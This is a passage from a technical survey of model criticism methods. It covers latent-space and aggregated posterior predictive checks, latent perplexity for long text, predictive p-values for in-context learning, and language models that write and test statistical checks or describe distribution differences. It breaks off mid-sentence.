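A slice shows where a model fails, and a good description shows what the failures have in common, but neither identifies the cause. In two slices of MNIST-Sum, for example, the model gives the wrong sum for certain pairs of digits. In one, it misreads a 3. In the other, it reads two 1s correctly but adds them up wrongly because they are not red, whereas 90% of the pairs of 1s in the data were. The first calls for more varied images of the digit 3, and the second for more pairs of 1s that are not red. Konforti and colleagues could distinguish the two causes only because their model outputs its intermediate concepts.

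When a classifier seems badly calibrated for a small group, the fault may lie in a few wrong test labels rather than in the model. In *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, Adebayo (2022) flipped some of the labels in six data sets and measured how much the calibration error for each group changed. The smallest group was always affected more than the largest, whether the wrong labels were in the training data or only in the test data.

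Common tools for explaining single predictions may not show why a classifier makes errors. Adebayo tested several, including heat maps of important pixels and rankings of training examples, and found that they were poor at revealing when a model relied on a misleading cue, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. A more direct approach is to change the suspected cause and see whether the errors disappear, for example by removing the tag or putting the same landbird on a different background.

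If an analyst suspects that a model fails on a group because of its training data, attribution can help trace the cause. Adebayo adapted influence functions to estimate how much each training example's label affects a group's calibration, instead of the loss on a single prediction. This gives the analyst a list of training labels to check.

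## How can a generative model or a language model be criticised?

Unlike a classifier, a generative model produces whole images or documents, which have countless features that could be compared with real data. The structure of many generative models suggests what to check. These models draw hidden, or latent, variables from an assumed distribution called the prior, then generate each example from them. The latent variables might represent the topics of a document or the slant of a handwritten digit.

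### Criticism in latent space

Seth, Murray and Williams (2019), in *Model Criticism in Latent Space*, compare hidden variables instead of data. For each real example, the critic works out which hidden values could plausibly have produced it and draws one of them at random. If the model is right, the draws from all the examples together follow the prior, because

$$\int p(z \mid x)\, p(x)\, dx = p(z)$$

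where z stands for the hidden variables and x for an example. Putting the real distribution of the data in place of p(x) gives the aggregated posterior, which is the distribution of hidden variables that the data imply. If it differs from the prior, something in the model is wrong. Seth and colleagues demonstrated the method on three classical kinds of model, including factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden factors.

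Suppose a model of exam results gives each student a hidden ability, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score on each question is the ability plus a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1. The real students have an average ability of 2. For a student who averages x̄ on D questions, the model's best estimate of ability is Dx̄/(D + 1). With ten questions each, the inferred abilities will average about 1.82. If the assumed distribution were right, they would average about 0, so the assumption about ability looks wrong.

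This narrows down the possible faults but doesn't identify which one is present. The inferred abilities would also average 1.82 if the students' abilities really averaged 0 and every question were two points easier than the model assumes. The method is also weak when each example contains little information about its hidden variables. With one question per student, the inferred abilities average only 1, because the prior pulls every estimate towards 0.

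Barkhof and Aziz (2022) applied model criticism to variational autoencoders trained on handwritten digits and English text. A variational autoencoder combines an encoder network, which infers hidden variables from an example, with a decoder network, which generates an example from hidden variables. Barkhof and Aziz checked the fit to the data and the choice of prior.

### Generating without the prior

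Most users of a generative model care about its output and not about its prior. Developers often keep a simple prior for training, then discard it and generate new examples from the hidden variables inferred from real data. Latent diffusion models, a common type of image generator, work this way. The aggregated posterior predictive check of Dutta and Moran tests this whole procedure. It has five steps:

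1. Split the data into a training set, an aggregation set and a held-out set.
2. Fit the model to the training set.
3. Infer the hidden variables behind each example in the aggregation set.
4. Simulate replicated data sets the size of the held-out set. For each new example, pick an aggregation example at random, draw hidden variables from those inferred for it, and generate data from them.
5. Compute the test statistic on the replicated data and the held-out data, and compare them to get a p-value.

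The third set is needed because the replicated data resemble the examples used to infer the hidden variables. The p-value is valid only if the held-out set is small compared with both the training set and the aggregation set. The random choice in the fourth step also matters. When Dutta and Moran used each aggregation example just once, the p-values were not uniform even for a correct model, because the replicated data sets were too similar to each other.

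In the exam example, scores generated from the prior have an average of 0, far from the real average of 2. Scores generated from the inferred abilities have the same average as those abilities. The last column of the table assumes a held-out set of 1,000 students.

| Questions per student | Average score generated from inferred abilities | Gap from the real average, in standard deviations of the replicated average |
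|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 22 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.6 |

With 100 questions, the model will usually pass even though its prior is as wrong as before, because each student's scores provide so much information about their ability that the prior hardly affects the estimate.

Dutta and Moran proved a similar result for a probabilistic version of principal component analysis. The p-value can be valid even if the prior is wrong, as long as each hidden variable affects many of the measurements. They also simulated 500 data sets with ten measurements and two hidden variables per example. The model assumed that the hidden variables formed one cluster centred on zero, but they formed two clusters centred elsewhere. The p-values from the new check were close to uniform, while samples from the prior almost always failed. The test statistic, the average of all the measurements, could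 not have revealed the two clusters by itself, but the generated data also looked right when plotted.

Results for variational autoencoders were more mixed. On artificial data with many extreme values, the p-values clustered near 0 and 1, although the procedure did about as well as autoencoders with more elaborate priors. For daily returns of two American stock indices, the test statistic was the share of days when both made an extreme move in the same direction. The p-values were consistent with a uniform distribution when new examples were generated directly from the inferred hidden variables, but not when they were generated from a diffusion model fitted to those variables. Dutta and Moran suggest that the diffusion model may have smoothed the hidden variables too much.

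Passing the check is evidence for the generating procedure, but not for the prior or the meaning of the hidden variables. In the extreme case where the encoder and decoder together copy every input exactly, the replicated data are real examples from the aggregation set. They will usually pass with any test statistic, even if the hidden variables are meaningless and the model can't produce anything new. Splitting the data does not prevent this, because copies of real examples are a fair sample of real data.

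A failure is also hard to interpret because the p-value reflects the combined effect of several possible sources of error. Dutta and Moran list four: a wrong model, an encoder that infers the hidden variables only approximately, imperfect training, and an aggregation set that is too small. An analyst who wants to criticise the prior should compare it with the inferred hidden variables, as Seth and colleagues do. The aggregated check is better for deciding whether the generated data are usable.

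### Criticising long documents

A language model does not usually come with hidden variables such as topics or section types. Deng, Kuleshov and Rush (2022), in *Model Criticism for Long-Form Text Generation*, borrow them from a second, simpler model that describes only the structure of a document. They use it to infer the structure of real and generated documents, then measure how probable each structure is. For a document with M sections of types z₁ to z_M, the measure is

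$$\text{latent perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{M}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(z_1,\dots,z_M)\big]\right)$$

where P is the structural model's probability and the average is over documents. Ordinary perplexity applies the same formula to words and the probabilities that the language model gives them. A perplexity of 10 means roughly that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

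A model can predict words well and still get the structure wrong. Deng and colleagues made artificial sequences with 50 hidden states each, where every state produced between 4 and 11 symbols. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reached a perplexity of 2.28 per symbol, close to the best possible value of 1.99. But its latent perplexity was 64.80, compared with 44.30 for the real data and 47.24 for a simple model with the correct structure. Predicting most symbols required knowing only the current state, so the transformer's errors in how states follow one another had little effect on its perplexity per symbol.

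They then fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, on medical papers, scientific preprints and Wikipedia articles. They trained some versions with section titles and others without. A classifier identified the type of each section in the generated articles. The table gives the results for medical papers, including people's judgements of how coherent the section order was.

| Source of the articles | Word perplexity | Latent perplexity | Human coherence score |
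|---|---|---|---|
| Real papers | – | 2.58 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2, trained with titles | 11.38 | 2.68 | 0.88 |
| GPT-2, trained without titles | 11.50 | 3.76 | 0.71 |
| GPT-Neo, trained with titles | 10.96 | 4.17 | 0.66 |
| GPT-Neo, trained without titles | 11.09 | 7.92 | 0.50 |

GPT-Neo was better at predicting words but worse at ordering sections. Human judgements followed the latent perplexity. When GPT-2 was trained on Wikipedia without titles, its most common fault was writing several sections in a row on the same subject. Titles helped even when any two neighbouring sections fitted within the model's memory.

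Deng and colleagues repeated the comparison for two other kinds of structure, coreference (how a text refers back to people and things) and topics. For coreference, latent perplexity on film articles was 6.26 for the real text, 7.22 for GPT-2 and 6.93 for GPT-Neo. Some of the unusual patterns were clearly mistakes, such as "himself" with no one nearby for it to refer to, but others were merely rare, so a difference from the data was not always an error. For topics, they used a structural model with 100 topics that recorded which ones tended to occur together. Under this model, the generated documents were about as probable as the real ones.

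Latent perplexity can fail to detect that a model produces some structures too often or too rarely. Suppose half of all real articles put methods before results and the other half put results first. A model that always put methods first would get the same latent perplexity as the real articles, because each order has a probability of one half. If one order were more common, a model that always used it would get a lower latent perplexity than the real articles. GPT-2 trained with titles scored 4.67 on Wikipedia, lower than the real articles' 4.80. A critic should therefore also compare how often each structure occurs in generated and real text, as Deng and colleagues did with a plot of section transitions and a table of how topics vary together. A two-sample test on the inferred structures would automate this comparison.

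These results are now mainly of historical interest. Increasing GPT-2 from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters improved its word perplexity but not its section order or coreference. Deng and colleagues noted that some abilities appear only in models with tens of billions of parameters, so larger models might not have the same faults. But they also cited a study from the same year by Sun and colleagues, which found that even the much larger GPT-3 did not assign a higher probability to a book's true next chapter than to other chapters.

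The method does not depend on the size of the model, so it could be used on current models. Chat models are harder to criticise this way because developers train them to give good answers rather than to reproduce the distribution of existing documents. A chat model's articles may therefore differ from Wikipedia's by design, and the critic would have to decide what data the model should resemble.

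### Is a prompted model suited to its task?

The choice of data is clearer when a user puts examples in the prompt. The prompt might contain ten film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, followed by a new review to label. When a language model uses the examples without any change to its parameters, this is called in-context learning. The fitted model here is the language model together with its prompt, and the critic asks whether it suits the task.

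*Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei, 2024) starts from a Bayesian view of in-context learning, in which the model has learned a range of possible explanations of the data it might see, each with a prior probability. The examples in the prompt make some explanations more probable than others, and the model's predictions average over them. A posterior predictive check would need to draw an explanation at random and simulate data from it. But a language model outputs only predictions, and its explanations, if it has any, are not available.

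Their solution is to let the model generate more examples, because a long enough data set reveals the explanation behind it. Suppose a Bayesian who knows nothing about a coin sees it land heads twice. Under a uniform prior, the probability of heads on the next toss is 3/4. The Bayesian could simulate that toss, update the probability, and repeat. After thousands of tosses, the share of heads would settle, perhaps at 0.9 in one run and 0.6 in another. Each run amounts to drawing one possible coin from the posterior distribution.

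The generative predictive p-value applies this idea to a prompted model:

1. Put the n real examples in the prompt and hold out some others.
2. Have the model write another example, including both the question and the answer. Add it to the prompt and repeat until there are N examples. The completed prompt takes the place of one explanation.
3. Have the model write n replicated examples, each based on the completed prompt alone.
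4. Compute the average loss on the replicated examples and on the held-out ones, given the completed prompt.
5. Repeat from the original prompt, and report how often the loss on the replicated examples was at least as high as on the held-out ones.

A low p-value means that the model assigns lower probability to real examples than to those it generates. Jesson and colleagues proved that this p-value equals the posterior predictive p-value if the completions are infinitely long, the model is Bayesian, and some technical conditions hold. They leave the error from shorter completions to future work.

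### Two losses

A version that needs less computation skips the second step and computes the loss given only the original prompt. This loss averages over all the explanations that fit the examples, whereas the loss in the full version depends on one explanation at a time.

The choice between the two versions matters when a model is uncertain about which explanation is right. Jesson and colleagues compare two models that both predict a value from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the first, the values lie within about 0.01 of some centre, but the location of the centre is uncertain. In the second, the centre is known to be close to 0, and the values are scattered around it. If the held-out value is 0.5, the version that needs less computation gives both models a p-value of about 0.62. The full version gives the second model the same p-value but gives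 the first about 0.006, because nearly every centre drawn from the first model is far from 0.5.

Jesson and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because no one should rely on the first model until it has more examples. But the full version's p-value is then far from valid. Even if the first model's probabilities were exactly right, the p-value for a single held-out value would always be below 0.007. A low p-value could therefore mean either that the model is unsuited to the task or that the prompt has too few examples.

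### The experiments

Jesson and colleagues tested whether the p-value could separate tasks a model does well from tasks it does badly or has never seen. The models for the first and third rows of the table were trained from scratch.

| Data | Model | Suitable tasks | Unsuitable tasks | Real examples | Generated examples | Replicated sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables of numbers | Small Llama-2-style transformer | Functions from random neural networks | Functions from a Gaussian process | 2–200 | 200 | 40 |
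| Text | Llama-2 7B | Sentiment of film reviews, topics of news stories | Whether two medical questions mean the same, whether one statement follows from another | 4–64 | 10 | 20 |
| Images, 8 by 8 pixels | Small Llama-2-style transformer | House numbers | Handwritten digits, photographs of objects | 2–8 | 8 | 100 |

They tried five thresholds for the p-value, from 0.01 to 0.5. The full version's accuracy was above 50% for text and above 67% for images at every threshold. These are modest standards, because labelling every task unsuitable would score about 50% and 67% if each data set counted equally. Two of the four text data sets and two of the three image data sets were unsuitable. The version that needs less computation also exceeded these figures, except on text when both the prompt and the threshold were small. With only 20 replicated sets, the p-values for text had to be multiples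 of 0.05, so thresholds of 0.01 and 0.05 both meant rejecting the model only if the p-value was zero.

The version that needs less computation wrongly rejected fewer suitable tasks, while the full version missed fewer unsuitable ones. The full version with a threshold of 0.05 was generally the most accurate overall. On tables of numbers, its p-values also tended to be lower when the model's prediction errors were larger, which was not true of the other version. The full version could therefore help determine when a system should not answer.

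But the ranking was reversed for Gemma-2 9B, another language model, on film reviews and medical questions. The full version rejected too many suitable tasks at every threshold, and the one that needs less computation was much more accurate. Someone with a new model would not know which version to trust without first trying both on tasks of known difficulty.

The p-value also doesn't measure ability, since a model can pass by guessing if its probabilities reflect its uncertainty. Suppose a model can't tell whether two medical questions mean the same thing, and gives each answer a probability of one half. Every answer, real or replicated, then has the same loss, so the answers provide no evidence against the model.

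Most of the loss comes from the questions, because Jesson and colleagues average it over every token in an example, and a pair of medical questions contains many more tokens than the word "similar" or "different". Llama-2 7B may have failed on these examples because real medical questions differ from the ones it writes, not because it answers them badly. Computing the loss on the answers alone would help distinguish these possibilities. Since the method already requires held-out examples with answers, an analyst should also count how many the model gets right. The p-value is likely to be more useful for open-ended tasks, where there is no single right answer.

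### Are language models Bayesian?

The full version of the check relies on the model behaving like a Bayesian when it extends its own prompt. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this by means of the martingale property:

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1,\dots,z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1,\dots,z_n)$$

This means that the model's prediction for the next observation must equal its prediction for any later one, if it has to simulate the observations in between. In the coin example, the probability of heads after two heads is 0.75. Simulating one more toss raises it to 0.8 if the result is heads and lowers it to 0.6 if it is tails. The average is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75. Simulated data adds no information, so it should not change the prediction on average.

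Any Bayesian model must have this property if the order of the data does not matter. Falck and colleagues had several language models, from Llama-2 7B to GPT-4, continue sequences drawn from simple known distributions, and compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian model.

| Data | Real observations | Simulated observations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50 | 25 | Most models consistent with the property; GPT-4 the main exception |
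| Coin tosses | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Normally distributed numbers | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients' symptoms and diagnoses, in words | 80 | 40 | Violations by both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty shrank as the prompt grew. It shrank more slowly for Llama-2 7B and GPT-3.5 than it would for a Bayesian learner. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

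Violations over long continuations are unsurprising because, as Falck and colleagues point out, a small chance of error at each step adds up. A model with a 1% chance of departing from the pattern at each step will do so at least once in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. Falck and colleagues also suggest that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin tosses than the largest GPT-3 model.

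A year later, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, replied to a related objection. A Bayesian's predictions do not depend on the order of the examples when order is irrelevant to the task, but a language model's often do. Chlon and colleagues argue that this does not settle the question, because one can measure how much the departures increase the expected loss. This increase equals the total divergence between the language model's predictions and the Bayesian ones. They found that the language models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to those based on a single best estimate, especially with few examples. (After two heads in two coin tosses, the single best estimate of the probability of heads is 1.) They traced the effect of order to positional encoding, the part of a transformer that records where each token stands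 in the text.

Other researchers continue to develop Bayesian accounts. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats a large model's output as resulting from inference about hidden concepts, and *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) also supports a Bayesian account. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) notes that Falck and colleagues found their violations on synthetic and toy tasks. It also explains that the martingale property alone guarantees a hidden variable that captures the uncertainty that more data could resolve, so the coin-tossing argument can work even for a model that was not built to be Bayesian.

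The two sides' findings are compatible because a language model's next prediction can be close to a Bayesian's even when its long continuations drift. Small errors accumulate when the model uses its own output as data. The version of the p-value that needs less computation is therefore better justified than the full version.

### The p-value without the premise

The version that needs less computation simulates examples from the prompted model and compares their loss with that of held-out examples. This makes it an ordinary plug-in check, which does not need the Bayesian premise. A low p-value still means that the prompted model describes the real examples badly, but it no longer concerns any hidden explanation.

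The full version loses more, because if the generated examples drift away from the task, the completed prompt no longer represents a plausible explanation of the real ones. The drift may then give the held-out examples a high loss, even though the model would have handled them well with the original prompt. This might be why the full version rejected so many suitable tasks for Gemma-2 9B, though Jesson and colleagues did not test it. Without the premise, the result is a score, and its usefulness depends on how well it has separated easy tasks from hard ones in the past.

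Short completions reduce the drift but make the p-values less accurate. Jesson and colleagues compared their p-values with exact ones from a Bayesian model of polynomial curves. With two generated examples, the full version of the method gave nearly the same results as the version that needs less computation, and it approached the exact values only as the number of examples rose to 100. The text experiments used ten, which may have been too few to settle on one explanation.

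An analyst can check for drift before choosing a version. The analyst records the model's predictions for some new questions with the original prompt, then averages its predictions for the same questions over many completed prompts. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, data the model generated are shifting its predictions, and only the version that needs less computation is safe to use.

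## Can a language model write the checks?

A predictive check depends on someone choosing a good test statistic. In the fish example, the number of zeros worked, but an analyst has to know something about both Poisson models and fishing to think of it. Choosing the statistic has therefore required an expert in both the model and the subject. Language models are trained on a lot of text about both, and they can also write the code for a test.

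Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, built a system that works as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of the data, including the meaning of each column, and the statistical model written as a program. It doesn't see the data or the model's predictions.
2. It writes a number of test statistics as short Python functions.
3. The system runs each function on the real data and on replicated data sets, and computes a p-value.
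4. It corrects the p-values for the number of functions and keeps only the significant ones.
5. The language model puts each remaining discrepancy into words, for someone who wants to improve the model.

Many of the functions compare subgroups. For a model of household levels of radon, a radioactive gas, one function calculated the standard deviation of basement measurements minus that of measurements on other floors. A model can get the overall spread right and still fail this test.

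The language model only proposes statistics, and a simulation tests whether each one reveals a discrepancy. A pointless statistic will usually give an unremarkable p-value and be discarded in step 4.

### A hundred tests

Suppose the language model proposes 100 statistics and the statistical model is perfect. If the p-values are valid, about five will fall below 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0005. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 100 × 0.0005, or 5%, however the tests are related. *You've Changed* (2025) uses the same correction when testing many features of a language model's text to detect whether the model has changed.

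This reduces the tests' power to detect real faults. The table assumes that a real fault shifts a normally distributed test statistic by three standard deviations, and that each test is one-sided in that direction. The second column also assumes that the tests are independent.

| Statistics tried | Chance of a false alarm without correction | Corrected threshold | Chance of detecting the fault after correction |
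|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 91% |
| 8 | 34% | 0.0063 | 69% |
| 24 | 71% | 0.0021 | 55% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.0005 | 39% |

Getting back to 91% with 100 statistics would take about 2.4 times as much data. In the fish example, the plug-in p-value of 0.006 for the number of zeros is significant if the analyst tried three statistics but not if they tried ten.

A strict threshold also requires many simulations. With only 100 replicated data sets, each statistic has about a 1% chance of a p-value of exactly zero even if the model is perfect. Multiplying that p-value by the number of tests doesn't change it. With 24 independent statistics, the chance of at least one such false alarm is 21%.

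Bonferroni is stricter than necessary if the statistics overlap, since it counts ten ways of measuring spread as ten separate tests. Because the statistics are programs, an analyst can instead run all of them on every replicated data set and see how often the most extreme result is as extreme as the one from the real data. Another option is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported results. The analyst reports the k smallest of m p-values, where k is the largest number for which the kth smallest is at most 0.05k/m. If ten of 100 p-values are below 0.005, all ten are reported. This procedure may suit someone who plans to follow up every criticism anyway.

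All these corrections assume the analyst knows how many statistics were tried. CriticAL's language model is not given the data, so the functions it writes are the only statistics tried. A critic with access to the data might implicitly reject hundreds of statistics before proposing one, and the analyst would need fresh data to test it.

### How good are the criticisms?

Li and colleagues first compared CriticAL with a language model that was given the data and predictions but ran no tests. They simulated radon levels that depended on the floor of the house and the uranium in the ground, and added two irrelevant columns, county and soil. The statistical model being criticized left out the floor. Of CriticAL's 20 criticisms, five were significant at the 1% level. Four of these correctly pointed to the floor, and the fifth correctly noted that the range of radon levels was wrong but didn't identify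 the reason. Another language model then revised the statistical model after each criticism. The untested criticisms often led it to add every available column, including the irrelevant ones.

This was a single artificial data set, so it doesn't show how often untested criticism goes wrong. Li and colleagues measured CriticAL's own rate of false alarms by pairing simulated data with either the correct model or one with a planted flaw, such as a normal distribution for data with heavy tails or a Poisson distribution for counts that varied too much. They used six kinds of pair, with 20 new data sets for each and 24 statistics per data set. False alarms occurred about as often as the chosen threshold allowed. At any given rate of false alarms, CriticAL found more of the flaws than a check of the mean and variance. But a fitted normal distribution already matches the data's mean and variance,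 so neither can reveal heavy tails. The result shows that the language model chose more useful statistics than these, at least for textbook flaws.

The next experiment used 36 pairs of real data sets and expert-written models from a public collection. Three PhD students with expertise in statistics compared criticisms of ten pairs without knowing which system had produced each criticism. Two language models then judged criticisms on a larger scale. They preferred CriticAL's criticisms to untested ones about 97% of the time for transparency, 98% for being specific to the model and 76% for being useful in revising it. The language models agreed with the students completely on the first two criteria and 80% to 90% of the time on the third. However, the criteria did not include correctness, and a criticism that comes with runnable code has an obvious advantage in transparency.

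Revising the models is a better test of usefulness. A language model rewrote the expert models in response to the significant criticisms, and Li and colleagues scored the revisions by estimated accuracy on left-out observations. The best revision beat the original by more than two standard errors in 82% of cases. The comparison with a critic that saw only the model's program was much closer, with CriticAL winning by more than one standard error in 59% of cases and losing in 29%. These percentages fit ten wins and five losses in 17 comparisons, and tossing a coin 15 times would give a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. Language models can evidently improve these expert models, but it isn't clear how much the tests contribute. Li and colleagues had also relaxed the corrected threshold to 0.15 for this experiment, reasoning that weaker discrepancies might still lead to better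 models.

Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) go further in *auto-psych* and drop the correction. Their system develops theories of why some sequences of coin tosses look more random than others, and recruits people online to test them. In each round, a critic adapted from CriticAL proposes eight statistics and reports any that are significant at 5%. A false alarm does fairly little harm here, because it only prompts another candidate theory, which the system discards if it fits the data badly. In all three runs with human participants, the system found a theory that fitted better than four based on the literature, though only slightly in one run. It recovered known theories less well without the loop that contains the critic, but removing that loop also removed the revisions to the theories.

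### Repairing faulty programs

Language models now write many statistical models. In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to write programs for simple modelling tasks. Most of the programs ran, but between 15% and 47% of those that ran were statistically wrong, depending on the language model. Ordinary software tests caught none of these errors, because such tests check only that a program runs and returns output of the right form.

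Xu and colleagues measured how well other checks detect such errors, using 200 programs with planted flaws of 14 kinds. They used a fixed set of statistics, such as the standard deviation and the number of zeros, instead of statistics written for each model.

| Checks | Flawed programs detected | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Software tests | 0% | 0% |
| Fitting the program to its own simulated data | 5% | 5% |
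| Predictive checks | 56% | 0% |
| Predictive checks, sampler diagnostics and the program's own simulated data | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus a search for a better standard model | 78% | 2% |
| Predictive checks, sampler diagnostics and comparison with the correct program | 88% | 2% |

The second row is so low because a program can be consistent with itself but wrong about the world. The last row is an upper bound, since anyone who had the correct program wouldn't need the check. The increase from 62% to 78% suggests that rival models, although unnecessary for criticism, help find some faults that the chosen statistics miss.

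The checks also helped with repairs. Feedback from the checks led to successful repairs of 84% of the 98 faulty programs that the more capable language models had written from scratch. The rate was 71% after a review by another language model, 46% with no feedback, and 36% when the model was told that its program had passed the software tests. The feedback from the checks described the symptom, such as too little spread, but not how to fix it. All four rates may be somewhat optimistic, because the rule for ending the repairs included a comparison with the correct program.

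A failed check often has several possible causes. When Xu and colleagues used simple rules to infer the type of flaw from the failed checks, the first guess was right 61% of the time. Three different flaws all looked like too little spread: counts that vary too much for the model, a prior that rules out the right values, and a prior that conflicts with the data.

Some automatic checks test only whether the computation is reliable, not whether the model matches the data. In *RefineStat*, Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic (2025) had small language models rewrite a program's prior or likelihood until the program passed at least five of seven such diagnostics. The Poisson model of the fish catches would pass them easily. Their system can reject such a model only if it happens to generate another that predicts better.

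### Differences in plain language

Python functions suit tables of numbers, but many properties of text are hard to program. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) used one language model to propose how two sets of texts differ, based on five samples from each. Another language model then checked each proposal on 400 random pairs. If one set comes from a model and the other from real data, the description serves as a witness function written in words.

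On 54 pairs of text collections that people had already described, one of the system's top five descriptions came close to a human one 76% of the time. A smaller model without special training or a checking step did so 7% of the time. For a well-known collection of text messages, the system reported that spam contained more hyperlinks. The researchers then gave a spam classifier trained on that collection ten of their own work messages containing links. It labelled all ten as spam, but when the researchers removed the links, it labelled none as spam. This is stronger evidence that the classifier relied on links than any p-value about the texts, because removing the links changed its output.

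Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, added a statement of the user's goal and kept half of the data for validation. On 300 artificial problems, GPT-4 found the planted difference 27% of the time with the goal and a checking step, and 8% with the goal but no checking step. On real collections, the system reported 3,296 differences. The researchers picked 21 promising ones for people to check on the held-out half, and 13 survived the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 10% limit on false discoveries. One came from comparing two language classifiers, where inputs that only the second got right were more often informal in tone than those that only the first got right.

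The language model overestimated the differences. It estimated that complaints about legroom were 38 percentage points more common in reviews of a low-price airline than in those of its parent company, while people put the gap at 16 points. Some of the excess probably comes from scoring the descriptions on the same half of the data used to generate them.

Later systems compare two language models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a system that gives both models 1,000 real user prompts and has a third model judge which of the two shows a suspected behaviour more. Standards of proof vary. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counts a difference as valid if a property is more than one percentage point more common in one set of documents than in the other. With 1,000 documents in each set, a property with the same underlying rate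 of 50% in both would pass by chance about a third of the time.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau et al., 2026) uses a stricter test. A language model sees a proposed difference and a new response, then judges which of the two models being compared wrote the response. The system keeps proposals that help the judge do better than chance, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. After ten facts were edited in one model, the system found that its answers had drifted towards the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. One of the edited facts involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. A standard yes-or-no questionnaire had shown almost no change.

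A description can pass the test and still be wrong. Pope and colleagues secretly instructed a model to adopt each of 36 personas, then tried to identify the persona from its answers on unrelated subjects. About 99% of subjects yielded a statistically valid difference, but only 65% yielded one that matched the persona. The other differences were typically related to the persona but vaguer. In every run, at least one subject revealed the persona, but an auditor who didn't already know the persona would have to pick that subject out from the rest.

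### Models that state no assumptions

CriticAL's evidence comes from statistical models whose assumptions are written in the program. A line that specifies a normal distribution suggests testing the tails and shows what to change if the test fails. The code of a large network describes its layers but reveals little of what the network assumes about film reviews or medical papers. A critic can still run Python functions on the network's outputs, and the corrections for multiple testing still work. But the critic has to choose the statistics from knowledge of the subject alone, and a failed test no longer identifies a line to rewrite.

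Text also lacks obvious quantities to compare. Participants in a study described in *Beyond One Output* (2026) had no shared definition of variety in a language model's answers. One asked whether stories with different plots are similar if they are all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido.

Automatically generated claims about networks are unreliable unless they are tested. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models look for patterns in the behaviour of text and image generators, such as drawing too many cats of one colour. They then tried to replicate each claim with 100 new queries. For existing methods that relied on the language model's own judgement, between 40% and nearly 100% of the claims were false.

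They then tested each claim on new queries, using e-values. An e-value is like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the hypothesis that there is no pattern. If that hypothesis is true, the average payout is at most 1. One way to compute an e-value from a p-value is 0.5/√p. To report k of K claims and keep the expected share of false ones to at most α, they need an e-value of at least K/(kα) for each reported claim. For 20 claims out of 100 and a limit of 10%, the threshold is 50, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.0001. Benjamini–Hochberg would require a p-value of only 0.02, but its usual guarantee doesn't hold for every kind of dependence between tests. E-values can also be multiplied across rounds of new queries, so three rounds with p = 0.01 each give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125.

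This brought false claims down to around the 10% target on average, but also lost 36% of the true discoveries. A new method, DISCO, found more true patterns under the same limit by basing the threshold on the number of hypotheses actually tested rather than a maximum fixed in advance. These findings describe what a model does, and they become criticisms only when someone supplies a standard, such as how often cats of that colour appear in real photographs.

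### Shared blind spots

Tests protect against false criticisms much better than against missed ones. If a language model never proposes counting zeros, no p-value will reveal the omission. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the fixed statistics caught only 26% of programs with the wrong link between inputs and probabilities, even when the correct program was available for comparison, because the wrong programs often matched the quantities being checked. Madras and colleagues found that their methods did worst on whether image generators draw patterns symmetrically. They suggest that language models have poorer intuitions about such an unusual subject.

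The risk is greater when the critic and the model were trained on similar data, since both may lack whatever the data lack. None of these experiments measures how much this matters. Doing so would require comparing related and unrelated critics on the same models.

Blind spots can also affect the measurement itself. A Python function that counts hyperlinks gives the same answer whoever wrote it, but a language model that reads each message may miss some, as the checking model in Zhong and colleagues' 2022 system did. A critic that miscounts the objects in a picture may also not notice when an image generator draws the wrong number.

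## How can one tell whether a criticism is right?

Suppose a critic finds that a spam filter wrongly flags 8% of genuine emails with links, but only 2% of those without. The critic blames the training data, in which most emails with links were spam. This criticism involves four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The gap is real | A valid test on new emails, with correct labels and an allowance for the number of groups examined |
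| The gap matters | Its size, how often it occurs and what the errors cost |
| The links in the training data cause it | An experiment that changes the links or the training data |
| Knowing about it helps someone | A comparison between people who have the criticism and people who don't |

A critic can detect a real difference but describe it wrongly. For example, when Pope and colleagues gave a language model secret personas, most of the differences they detected were real, but about a third of the descriptions did not match the persona.

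### Real but unimportant

Suppose a model gives every patient a 0.50 probability of recovery and the true rate is 0.51. With n patients, the observed rate has a standard error of 0.5/√n, so on average the gap measured in standard errors is

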